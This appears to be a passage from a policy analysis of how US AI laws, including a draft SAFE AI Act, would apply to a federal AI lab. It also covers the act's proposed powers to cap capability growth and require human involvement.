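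A law written for companies might not cover a state-owned lab. Courts generally assume that the word "person" in a federal law doesn't include the government, and the Supreme Court used that reasoning in 2019 to stop the Postal Service from using a patent procedure. State laws would be even weaker against a federal lab. In 2022 the Supreme Court struck down a Washington law that made it easier for sick Hanford workers to claim compensation, because the law singled out federal contractors. California and New York therefore couldn't count on enforcing their AI laws at a federal lab unless Congress agreed. The SAFE AI Act would leave room for stronger state laws, but it would need to name federal labs explicitly.

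The draft would also let the federal testing centre require developers to limit how quickly their models' capabilities grow, or how much they put into developing them, and to keep people meaningfully involved. Hashim and colleagues think this could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. This power weakens one of the best arguments for a single national project, because American companies could slow down together, each knowing that the others had to obey the same limit, while remaining separate from the government and from each other. But most of the act would take effect only 18 months after it passed. Until then, the government would mainly have emergency orders, which are useful against a danger someone has already noticed.
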